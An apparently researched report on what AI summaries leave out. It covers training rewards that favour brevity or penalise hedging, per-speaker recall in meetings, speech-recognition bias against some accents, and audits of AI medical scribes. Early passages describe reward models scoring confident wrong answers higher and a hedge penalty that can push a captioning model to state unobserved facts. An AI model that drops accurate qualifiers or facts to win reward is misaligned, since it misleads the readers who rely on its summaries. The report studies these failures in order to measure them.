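Without controls on length, training often makes answers longer. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), answers grew rapidly during training when there was no length penalty, because the reward favoured longer ones. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that a reward model, which scores answers during training, tended to score longer ones higher, with a correlation of 0.34. Training on people's preferences therefore does not always make models brief.

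A preference for confidence is a more plausible general cause of lost qualifiers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they expressed doubt. The models' accuracy in choosing the correct answer also fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty. The tests expressed doubt through general phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", which a reader may reasonably find unhelpful. They don't show that reward models penalise a specific limit reported by the source, such as "over 26 weeks".

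Some developers penalise cautious wording on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a training method for image-captioning models that allows one to three hedges, such as "possibly", "might" or "appears", in a caption of typical length (150 to 300 words). Each further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it by 39%. The penalty is meant to stop models from scoring higher by hedging everything. But if a camera shows only a man holding a card at a till, "appears to pay" is the accurate description. A model that had used up its allowance would score higher by saying that he paid, or perhaps by leaving the payment out.

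*Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a model trained to shorten job descriptions for a search system. Its training reward combined a length penalty with a score from the model that uses the summaries. The chosen version cut descriptions by 93% while keeping the loss in search quality within 2%. The developers believe the model had to drop information to shorten the text that much. The removed text made little difference to search, but the reward would have done little to preserve facts that matter to applicants and not to the search system.

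*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a length penalty. One model summarised partly finished solutions to mathematics problems so that another could continue from the summary. The full reward penalised length and favoured summaries from which the second model continued much as it would have from the original reasoning. To test whether shortness alone explained the improvement, the researchers trained a version with only the length penalty. Its summaries were short, with a median of 139 tokens (words or parts of words), but the solutions became much less accurate.

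That is good evidence that rewarding only brevity can remove necessary information, and that a better reward can protect it. It doesn't show that inconvenient facts are removed more often than others. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) trained models to favour completeness, conciseness or a balance, depending on the prompt. They found a trade-off between the two, but didn't examine which kinds of fact the concise summaries lost.

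The video evidence is no more specific, because the results for the preference-trained model in ARGUS and for video-SALMONN 2 don't isolate the effect of rewarding brevity.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

To find out whether training for brevity creates a bias against inconvenient facts, a tester would train two versions of one base model. Both would get the same recordings, number of training steps and rewards for accuracy and completeness, but only one would also be rewarded for brevity. Any penalty for cautious wording would have to be the same for both, since it could make a model drop qualifiers even without a reward for brevity.

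Both versions would then summarise new recordings containing matched facts, such as the cashier's exculpatory and incriminating statements. The tester would ask for 50, 100 and 200 words and compare summaries of the same actual length. Otherwise, the brevity-trained version might lose more facts only because it wrote less. Invented results for 100-word summaries might look like this:

| Version | Exculpatory facts lost | Incriminating facts lost | Difference |
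|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without a brevity reward | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| Trained with a brevity reward | 30% | 18% | 12 points |

The number that matters is the change in the difference:

effect on selection = difference with the brevity reward − difference without it.

The gap between the shares of exculpatory and incriminating facts lost is 12 percentage points in the brevity-trained version and 6 in the version trained without a brevity reward. Only the increase of 12 − 6 = 6 points can be due to the reward, because the other 6 were present without it. If the brevity-trained version had lost 28% of exculpatory facts and 22% of incriminating ones, it would have become worse overall without becoming more selective. Brevity training might also reduce both losses, since practice at writing briefly could teach the model to fit more into 100 words.

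The tester should also request summaries with no length limit. If the brevity-trained version still omits exculpatory facts more often than the other version, it has learned to leave them out even when space allows. If the difference appears only at 50 words, the limit itself is the more likely cause. In either case, the tester should ask both versions directly about the facts to confirm that they can find them in the recording, because training might also have changed what they detect.

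The tester would need to train each version several times, because two runs with identical rewards can produce somewhat different models. Summarising thousands of recordings with the same pair of models wouldn't remove that chance difference. The tester would then compare the variation between runs with the effect of the reward. The same models could also summarise recordings with other matched facts, such as an objection raised by one speaker or by most of the group.

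## Whose statements go missing when many people speak

A meeting summary can include most of the facts on the list but leave out one person's only objection, and overall recall would barely change. A tester who wants to know whose statements a system omits has to calculate recall separately for each speaker or group.

### Recall by speaker

The tester adds two labels to each fact on the list: who stated it, and which position it supports, such as for or against a plan. Then, for each group,

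group recall = facts stated by the group that the summary conveys ÷ all facts stated by the group.

A group can be one speaker, everyone who held the same position, or everyone with a particular accent. If several people made the same point, it stays a single entry with several names attached.

The tester should also note whether the summary credits each statement to the right person. If one member raised a safety concern and the summary reads "Members raised a safety concern," a reader learns about the concern but can't tell who raised it, or that only one person did.

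A gap in recall between two groups may arise only from when people spoke. Suppose a system conveys 70% of the facts stated near the start or end of a meeting and 40% of those stated in the middle, whoever states them. If the majority states 80 facts near the start or end and 20 in the middle, recall for the majority is 64%. If the minority states 10 near the start or end and 30 in the middle, recall for the minority is 47.5%. The minority's statements are still missing, but because timing explains the whole gap, the remedy is to improve how the system handles the middle of a long transcript.

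With enough meetings, a regression can estimate the separate effects of the speaker's group, speaking time, place in the meeting, the fact's importance, and how many people made the same point on the odds that a fact survives into the summary. But a minority view is almost by definition one that few people state, so adjusting for repetition can remove the very effect the tester is looking for. It is safer to report the gap both with and without that adjustment. A staged meeting gives a clearer answer, because the tester can have one speaker raise an objection in one version and several speakers raise it in another.

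### What fair coverage would mean

Whether a gap is unfair depends on what counts as a fair summary. In an invented example, ten councillors discuss a plan to narrow a road. Nine speak in favour for a minute each, all saying that it would save money. The tenth speaks against it for six minutes, arguing that the narrower road would block fire engines. She is 10% of the speakers but has 40% of the speaking time.

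A summary could give each position space in proportion to its number of speakers or their speaking time, or it could mention each distinct position at least once. The table applies these three standards to four possible summaries.

| Summary | In proportion to speakers | In proportion to time | Each position mentioned | Safety reason conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words on the case for the plan | Fails | Fails | Fails | No |
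| 90 words on the case for the plan, then "One councillor opposed the plan and spoke at some length." | Passes | Fails | Passes | No |
| 60 words on the case for the plan and 40 on the safety objection | Fails | Passes | Passes | Yes |
| "Nine councillors supported the plan. One objected that it would block fire engines." | Fails | Fails | Passes | Yes |

The last summary gives the objection 8 of its 13 words, so it fails both proportional standards, yet readers learn from it how the council divided and why. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize proportional space similarly in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*. A summary can use words such as "most" and "a few" to show how common a view is, and giving a popular view more sentences often just repeats it.

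Their alternative, Equal Coverage, splits the summary into single statements and checks which of the original texts support each one. A group's coverage is the average share of the summary's statements that a text from that group supports. Then

Equal Coverage score = average over the groups of |group's coverage − coverage of all texts|,

where 0 is perfectly even. If a summary of the council meeting said only that the plan would save money and that it would block fire engines, each councillor's speech would support one statement out of two. Coverage would be 50% for both sides and the score would be 0.

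A summary of things that nobody said would also score 0, so the score means little without recall. This weakness may have affected the results when Li, Zhang and colleagues tested thirteen language models on five collections of written reviews, tweets and news articles. In every collection, randomly picked sentences were at least as even by this score as any model's summaries. This is probably because a random sentence often matches only the text it came from, which keeps coverage low for everyone.

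They also propose Coverage Parity, a measure for whole systems. It averages each group's difference over many summaries before removing the plus or minus sign, so tilts in opposite directions cancel out and a steady tilt towards one side remains. Almost all the models had such a tilt.

A summary can't mention every position when hundreds of people each say something different. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses a compromise called justified representation. If a summary has room for k opinions from n people, any group of at least n/k people who share an opinion should have at least one member whose view appears. With ten councillors and room for five opinions, this protects groups of two or more, but a lone objector isn't guaranteed a place.

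None of these standards depends on how much a statement matters. For a reader who has to decide about the road, the risk to fire engines is a critical fact, however many people mentioned it. A sensible rule for this reader's summary is to put critical facts first, then mention each distinct position at least once, with its main reason and the number of people who held it. In a large consultation, covering every position would take too much space, so justified representation is a reasonable minimum for everything except the critical facts.

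### Minority opinions in large consultations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of written opinions. A thousand Americans gave their views on US tariffs, and another thousand described how AI had changed their lives. Each person said whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Language models summarised each set of 1,000 opinions, and a judge model scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

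Every model's summaries scored lower for people who considered themselves a minority. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

The researchers had 4,500 people other than the contributors each write an opinion and then rate a summary from 1 to 5. They trained the judge on responses from 3,600 of them and kept the other 900 for testing. The judge's 0-to-1 range corresponds to eight points on the rating scale, because the training data also included comparisons that could fall outside 1 to 5. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about 0.6 of a rating point, and 0.02 is less than 0.2. The judge's scores for representation correlated 0.47 with people's ratings on the topics used for training, but only 0.20 on two new topics.

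The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions on ten topics, with 300 opinions on each. The unusual opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest on average, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001, so group size didn't cause the gap. But the judge may still give lower scores to anything unusual, whether or not the summary included it.

Some of the unusual opinions were reasonable to leave out. One person used AI to help grow a kombucha culture, which few readers of a summary of AI's effects would need to know. People who called themselves a minority didn't always hold unusual opinions. One was unsure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data, much like many other contributors. The two methods mostly picked out different people, with an overlap of less than 10%.

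The results are good evidence of a consistent but modest tilt against minority opinions. An average gap can't show whether the summaries represented many minority opinions slightly less well or left a few out completely. Measuring recall for each position would distinguish the two.

### Speakers in the European Parliament

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) measures coverage speaker by speaker. Five models summarised the official transcripts of 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. Another model then extracted what each summary attributed to each speaker, and software compared those extracts with the original speech. Three experts checked a sample of 30 extractions and judged 96% of them accurate.

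The comparison used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A small example about office spending shows why the speaker-by-speaker step matters. John wants more money for doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries. When BERTScore compared whole texts, an accurate paraphrase scored 0.62, lower than a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions (0.72) and one that left out Ringo (0.71). When each speaker was scored separately, the paraphrase scored highest, at 0.56, and the other two scored 0.50 and 0.51.

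Speaking order had the largest effect. The table gives scores for the first, middle and last speakers in a debate, estimated from the study's published regression. In the direct method, the model summarised the whole transcript at once. In the stepwise method, it summarised each speech under headings such as position, argument and proposal, combined the material under each heading, and then wrote the final summary.

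| Model | Direct: first, middle, last | Stepwise: first, middle, last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.18, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

The stepwise method made coverage more even in all five models, but in the three strongest, some of the improvement came from covering the first speakers less. For Claude Haiku, this accounted for most of the change. Phi-4 and Gemma 3, both small models, left many of the middle speakers out of their direct summaries altogether.

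Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers didn't reduce the effect of speaking order, and it lowered GPT-5's scores overall. Instructions were also unreliable in the tests of position across several videos. A related remedy for summaries of written opinions is to have the model count how often each opinion occurs before it writes. According to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), this can improve coverage of minority opinions in larger models, but it works less consistently in smaller ones, which may count less accurately.

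Speeches in languages with fewer written resources also scored lower, and the stepwise method didn't generally fix this. Their scores were still lower when the models received the official English translations, so the models' ability to read other languages can't be the only cause. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the translations may have lost information. The scoring software may also handle those languages less well, and the sample had few speeches in them.

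Summaries by the Claude models included more of what left-of-centre parties said than of what other parties said. Phi-4 showed a similar difference, but only with the stepwise method, because its direct summaries omitted too many speakers for a party difference to appear. The difference was mainly in recall, meaning the models left out more of what the other parties said rather than misrepresenting it more. The comparison accounted for speaking order but not for speech length or whether someone else had already made the same points. Those factors could explain part of the gap.

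### Conclusions that survive without their reasons

A summary can mention every speaker and still leave out the substance of an objection. In *ARC*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) tested which parts of an argument remain in summaries of 1,049 written Canadian court opinions and 40 computer graphics papers. In the court opinions, they separated the legal issue, the court's reasons and its conclusion. A language model split each important argument into single facts, and a judge model marked each fact as conveyed, missing or wrong.

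The eight models they tested were small and had freely available weights. The best one conveyed 68% of the important material across 100 of the court opinions. Missing facts outnumbered wrong ones by at least twelve to one in every model's summaries, so checking only for fabrications would have missed nearly all the errors.

The models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons. To check whether length or position explained this, Elaraby and Litman compared arguments of similar length and, separately, looked at documents with most of their arguments near the beginning or the end. The models still covered conclusions better in both checks. In the scientific papers, the models more often left out claims about earlier research.

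If meeting summaries follow the same pattern, a summary of the road debate would be more likely to report that the council backed the plan than to explain why one councillor didn't. But the pattern needs testing on recordings, because a meeting may reach no conclusion, whereas a court opinion builds towards a ruling.

### When speech recognition loses a speaker

The deliberation, parliamentary and ARC studies all used written material, so speech recognition couldn't affect their results. In a recorded meeting, the software may lose a person's words before the model that writes the summary receives them. The usual measure of this is

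word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely available speech recognition models on about 26,000 recordings of US speakers. Every model had its highest error rate on Black speakers. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Differences in vocabulary can't explain these results, because the speakers all read from the same set of sentences. Unequal recognition could be one reason why Radwan and colleagues found lower scores for summaries of recordings with Black participants.

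Some errors are hard to notice because the transcript still reads well. In a separate set of recordings, Whisper-large-v3 transcribed an Indian-accented speaker's "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". The new sentence contains no sign of the error, so a summary of the transcript would leave out the original statement.

Newer systems haven't reliably closed the gap in error rates between accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared the error rate for a standard US or southern British accent with the highest rate for any accent. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. Choosing the worst accent makes the gap larger than it would be for a typical minority accent, and most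 speakers were reading aloud rather than talking freely.

The largest differences come from speech impairments. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of people with dysarthria, a condition in which damage to the nervous system makes speech unclear. The leading services had error rates of about 1 to 2% for mild cases, but every service exceeded 51% for severe ones. The exact rates are uncertain because the study had only eight speakers, four of them with severe dysarthria, but there is little doubt that the difference is large.

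Speech habits affect transcription accuracy even among people without such a condition. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) examined five-minute samples from 13 speakers. The man who hesitated most had about an average number of errors, because most of his hesitations were "uh" and "um", which the software handled well. Another man, whose hesitations were mostly repeated or broken-off words, had the most errors.

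Very short answers are a particular risk in meetings, where a single "no" may be someone's whole contribution. *CARB* (2026) found error rates of 34 to 68% for one-word responses, depending on the model. Giving the models context lowered the error rate but also made them more likely to write the expected answer when the speaker had said something else. The test didn't involve votes or objections, but the same tendency could erase an unexpected "no".

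Models that process sound directly also have this problem. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial speech models with spoken comprehension questions. One answered 93.8% correctly for voices with a General American accent and 88.1% for voices with a Mandarin accent. The other scored 94.6% and 89.8%. The texts and speaking styles were the same, so the difference came from the voice.

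### Whether the loss reaches the summary

A language model can often work out what speakers meant from a faulty transcript. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025) reports a test in which Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 200-word summaries of real meetings, using different research teams' transcripts of recordings that averaged six minutes. The transcripts' error rates, which also counted words credited to the wrong speaker, ranged from about 11% to 70%, yet most of the differences in GPT-4o's ratings of the summaries were within the margin of error. Similarly, in *Rethinking Meeting Effectiveness* (2026), software rated how effective meetings were. Its ratings agreed with people's about as well when it used machine transcripts with a 32% error rate as when it used accurate ones.

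These results are reassuring about the general content of a meeting, but neither test measured recall for each speaker. People in a meeting repeat one another, so a model can recover a repeated point from whichever speaker the software transcribed well, but it can't recover a point from elsewhere in the transcript if one person made it once.

An average error rate can also hide the loss of one person's statements. If ten people speak for the same length of time and the software has an error rate of 5% for nine of them and 60% for the tenth, the overall rate is only 10.5%. The transcript would look good, and a summary of it could get a high rating without including anything the tenth person said. Cheng, Clemmensen and Das (2026) add in *Beyond Word Error Rate* that the error rate counts words and doesn't measure whether the meaning survived. The tester should therefore check each speaker's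 listed facts in the transcript as well as each speaker's error rate.

Some systems have a language model correct the transcript before summarising it, and facts can disappear during this correction too. *OSynth* (2026) warns that when the original transcript is poor, the correction can become an unannounced summary. The tester should therefore save both the original and the corrected transcript.

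The tester can check whether speech recognition caused a gap by correcting one speaker's words by hand, leaving everyone else's as the software wrote them, and having the system summarise the meeting again. Summaries vary from run to run, so the tester needs several from each transcript. If the speaker's recall rises from 40% to 75%, for instance, recognition errors caused much of the loss. If it stays at 40%, the summariser is leaving out statements that it received correctly.

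## Checking clinical notes written from recorded consultations

An AI medical scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then reviews, edits and signs. In a survey of 598 British general practitioners published in 2026, 40% said they were using one, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). Researchers have audited these notes for omissions more than any other kind of summary made from recordings, so the audits are the best evidence of how often commercial products leave things out and how much that rate depends on the counting method.

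### How an audit works

*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) reports a small audit of five simulated rounds based on real cases. In these rounds, doctors, nurses and other staff discuss each patient's condition and treatment. Two physicians read each transcript and listed the clinical details that belonged in the note, about 100 per case. They then added anything a model had made up, so that the list covered both omissions and fabrications.

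Three physicians, one of whom had not helped write the list or the models' instructions, classified each item as correct, omitted, partly wrong or fabricated. Their agreement before discussion was 0.58 (kappa), and they settled their differences together. They agreed much more closely, at 0.91, on how much harm each error could do, and judged that most could do little or none.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet omitted 21.6% of the items and its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, omitted 9.3%. Both models are now old. Both left out a nurse's concern about isolating a patient for flu, and a patient's use of the opioid painkiller oxycodone at home. Better instructions also cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's omissions on one case from 31.6% to 18%, but the note grew from 364 words to 519, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra length.

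Testers who simulate a visit can know in advance what the patient should mention. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) used 14 simulated visits in which actors had learned their part from a storyboard. Two experts drew up the fact list from the transcript, using the storyboard as a guide. Simulation also lets testers run the same visit through several products, but real visits tend to be longer and messier.

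### What the audits found

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part aloud and a trainee doctor read the physician's, while one of two commercial AI scribes drafted a note from the conversation. Two trainees read each script for each product, which produced 44 draft notes. The trainees looked for errors in the drafts, and two reviewers categorized the errors.

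Of the 44 notes, 31 contained errors. Omissions made up 55 of product A's 66 errors (83%) and 33 of product B's 61 (54%). Product B's share was lower partly because it omitted less (1.5 omissions per note, against 2.5 for product A) and partly because it produced more irrelevant or misplaced text.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven AI scribes on eight consultations performed by actors. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, and the median number per consultation ranged from one to six across products. Four doctors graded every error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). The average grade was 4 or more for 5.3% of omissions, compared with 18.8% of fabrications. But omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of these severe errors.

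To combine number and severity, Draper and colleagues gave each error a score of

impact = eʷ − e,

where w is the average grade and e is about 2.718. A fatal error scores about 146 and a negligible one, graded 2, scores 4.67, so one fatal error counts as much as 31 negligible ones. The doctors' grades justify the order, but the steepness of the curve is the researchers' choice.

The products also seemed to have a fixed target length for their notes. Their notes on a consultation of about 11 minutes were no longer than those on one of about five minutes, so they had to leave out more detail from the longer visit. However, longer notes didn't have significantly fewer errors, and eight consultations are too few to separate the effects of length and subject.

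The largest set of human labels comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They tested 18 versions of a note-writing system, each on 25 mock primary care consultations, and recruited 50 doctors to check the resulting 450 notes. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of a note. They also marked each clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note didn't convey. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

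Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a fabrication. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) were omissions, and the doctors classed 286 of those as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The researchers were affiliated with a company that sells such software. The figures pool results from good and bad versions of the system, so they don't describe any one product.

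A version that extracted facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from them made 235 omissions and 54 fabrications in 25 notes, compared with 138 and 9 for a version that wrote directly from the transcript. Extracting facts first may therefore not protect against omissions in clinical notes, although Cahyono found that listing the essential points first protected them in short answers. A likely reason for the difference is that the note-writing step received only the extracted facts, so it couldn't recover anything the extraction had missed.

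*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 64 (18%) and fabrications in 41 (11.5%). They rated the omissions in seven drafts (2%) as posing a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected them. One of the seven left out what the patient had said about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication.

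In the survey, physicians reported whether the draft lacked anything they would have included without the AI. This standard suits the reader's needs well, since the reader is often the physician, but it also varies with each physician's habits. The physicians had volunteered to try the scribe, and they assessed the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit.

### An audit of 565 notes

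In August 2026, Fox, Markham and colleagues published *One note in three*, a much larger comparison of commercial products. They ran 142 consultations through three unnamed scribes and collected 565 notes. They wrote 40 of the consultations themselves, and the rest were existing recordings or transcripts of simulated visits. The researchers sell evaluation software, but not scribes.

A language model searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each of these, and a third decided when they disagreed. This left 618 confirmed errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

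Several searches could turn up the same mistake, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The rate also depends on the test conditions, because the products had no patient records and often invented a name, sex or date that a record might have supplied. Without those findings, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

Omissions made up 143 of the findings (23.1%) and affected 15.4% of the notes. The largest group of findings concerned allergies and medicines. One patient answered a question about allergies, but the note recorded a prescription and no allergy status. Another note left out the clinician's advice that the patient, a nurse, should stay off work.

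One product often left out the diagnosis that the clinician had given the patient. In one case, the clinician said that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis. These omissions were found in 22 consultations and none came from the other two products, so the cause is probably how that product lays out its notes. The omissions are an exception to the pattern Elaraby and Litman found in court opinions, where conclusions were preserved better than the reasons for them.

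Some omissions led to fabrications, because the resulting note contradicted the recording. A clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Notes from two of the products kept the proposal but left out the correction, and recorded the splint as treatment the patient had received.

Fox and colleagues couldn't fit the error into any of the published categories. All 11 findings of this kind came from that one consultation and represent about two distinct errors, so nobody knows how common this kind of error is. A tester could find out by writing retractions into scripted visits and comparing the resulting notes with notes from versions in which the clinician doesn't retract anything.

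### Why the rates can't be ranked

Fox and colleagues point out that NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions. But a supplier could report very different rates for the same notes. The table shows each audit's published omission figure and, in the last column, omissions as a share of all the errors it counted. Most of these shares are recalculated from the published totals.

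| Audit | What the published figure counts | Published figure | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript sentences omitted | 3.45% | 90% |
| Draper and colleagues | Errors that were omissions | 83.8% | 84% |
| Biro and colleagues | Errors that were omissions | 83% and 54% | 69% for both products together |
| Verma and colleagues, older and newer model | Listed items omitted | 21.6% and 9.3% | 70% and 47% |
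| Taylor | Notes with an omission | 18% | 45% |
| Fox and colleagues | Notes with a confirmed omission | 15.4% | 23% |

Asgari and colleagues report the lowest published omission rate and the highest share of errors. Their 3.45% is small because the denominator counts every sentence anyone spoke, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain, so it doesn't mean that the notes conveyed 96.55% of the relevant facts. The same 1,712 omissions average 3.8 per note across the 450 notes, or 0.64 per note if only major omissions are counted.

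Omissions appear a little over twice as common as fabrications in the published rates (3.45% against 1.47%), but the two percentages have different denominators. Per note, there were 3.8 omitted sentences and 0.42 sentences with a fabrication, a ratio of nine to one.

Measuring omissions as a share of all errors has its own drawback, because the share falls when a product makes more errors of other kinds. If a scribe made four omissions and one fabrication per note, omissions would be 80% of its errors. Three more fabrications per note would lower the share to 50%, though the number of omissions would be the same.

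Some rates include only errors that could cause harm. Taylor's rate falls from 18% to 2% when it includes only omissions that risk serious harm. Fox and colleagues describe a supplier that reported that its notes captured 90.2% of the information, but it counted missing information as a defect only if it was major or critical.

Converting every audit to the same denominator still wouldn't make the rates comparable, because reviewers apply different standards. Fox and colleagues measured the effect of the standard by reviewing 1,295 of the proposed errors again, changing the instruction but keeping the same model, notes and transcripts. The model confirmed 9.3% of the errors when told to refute any it reasonably could, and 79% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct. Of the 115 notes in this sample, 27.8% had at least one confirmed error under the strict instruction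 and 96.5% did under the lenient one.

Neither figure is the true rate. The strict instruction makes omissions particularly hard to confirm, because confirming one requires judging what the note should have contained. The panel of models confirmed 24.6% of the proposed fabrications but only 6.1% of the proposed omissions. This largely explains why omissions are a much smaller share of errors here than in the other audits.

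To check whether the panel had rejected real omissions, Fox and colleagues had a model examine 40 of its rejections. The model classed 42.5% as immaterial and 22.5% as unnecessary in that kind of note. In another 25%, the fact was elsewhere in the note, so the panel was right to reject them under the definition of omission used here. The model considered 7.5% to be real omissions.

The clinicians were less strict than the panel. The researchers hid 13 alleged errors of various kinds among the findings the clinicians checked. The panel had rated these important but rejected them, while the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. The clinicians also accepted almost every confirmed finding, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they saw.

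Human judgment isn't a firm standard either. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether errors flagged in clinical notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

This audit found an omission in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor's pilot found one in 18%. The audit used models with a strict instruction and a full transcript, while the pilot used physicians relying on memory. Both methods undercount omissions, so the similarity of the two figures doesn't show that either is accurate.

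### How much clinicians' own notes leave out

Clinicians also leave things out of their notes, so an AI scribe's omission rate alone doesn't show whether it makes records worse. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024) compared transcripts of 49 filmed visits at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics with the clinicians' own notes. Only 31% of notes had nothing missing about the medical issues that patients had raised, compared with 49% for issues that clinicians had raised.

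Weiner and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which actors posing as ordinary patients visited physicians. Across 105 visits, the physicians' notes left out 455 findings (4.3 per visit) and contained 181 false ones, so omissions made up 72% of the errors. Omissions also predominate in most scribe audits, so this pattern is not unique to AI.

Asgari and colleagues cite research that found about four omissions in the average note written by a person, close to the 3.8 omitted sentences per note in their own test. The two figures are hard to compare because a single fact can take several sentences of conversation, and different reviewers counted each figure. Asgari and colleagues also say that refining the system brought major errors below the rates reported for people. To establish this, the same reviewers would have to check notes written by people and by the system for the same visits,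 without knowing who wrote which.

Two studies compared notes by clinicians and AI scribes on the same visits, with opposite results. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports on five clinics at Gold Coast Hospital and Health Service in Australia, where a scribe ran silently while clinicians wrote their notes as usual. For 18 visits, a senior clinician scored both notes using a transcript. The scribe's notes averaged 4.56 out of 5 for thoroughness, against 3.94 for the clinicians' notes. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 against 4.67).

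The Veterans Health Administration ran the other comparison. According to RT, a magazine about respiratory care, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from audio recordings of five standardised visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know who had written each note, scored the clinicians' notes higher in all five cases, including for thoroughness. The recordings were deliberately difficult. TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* reports that they included background noise, speech muffled by face masks and non-native English speakers, and that the scribes handled these less consistently than the clinicians did.

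The results may differ partly because the clinicians were working under different conditions. The Australian clinicians were writing up ordinary appointments, while those in the American test worked from a recording and knew that writing the note was the task, which should have made it easier to be thorough. The Australian result is therefore closer to what clinicians write on a working day.

The Australian evidence is much weaker. The only rater belonged to the team running the trial, and there is no sign that he scored the notes blind. Both studies used versions of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, a questionnaire with a 5-point scale for each aspect of quality. Fox and colleagues cite a test of the original version on 220 emergency department notes, in which two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.07. Averaging scores from 30 raters reduces the effect of such disagreement,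 but a single rater's scores for 18 pairs of notes are not enough to establish whether scribes are more thorough.

A thoroughness score doesn't measure the number of omissions. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) rated the notes from six products as good or excellent but found omissions with every product.

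### What patients said

Weiner and colleagues found the largest gap in how clinicians recorded psychosocial issues, such as a patient not having enough food. The issue appeared in 92% of notes when the clinician had brought it up, but in only 45% when the patient had. The clinicians may not have recognised some of these issues as important, or may have thought someone else should deal with them.

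A scribe could in principle correct this, because it doesn't depend on the clinician's attention, but the audits give some reason to doubt that it does. Draper and colleagues advise clinicians to check especially for missing psychosocial details and medicines. One doctor in the Australian trial said that when a visit covered several problems, the scribe sometimes emphasised the more minor ones.

Notes can also lose what the patient said when a consultation is interpreted. Rabotin and colleagues planted interpreter mistakes in scripted visits, ten in interpreting patients and ten in interpreting clinicians. One AI scribe carried eight of the ten mistakes in interpreting patients into its notes, and the other carried all ten. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting clinicians, the first scribe carried over three and the second two. The scribes could presumably use the clinician's original English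 from the recording, but they seldom recovered what the patient had said in Spanish.

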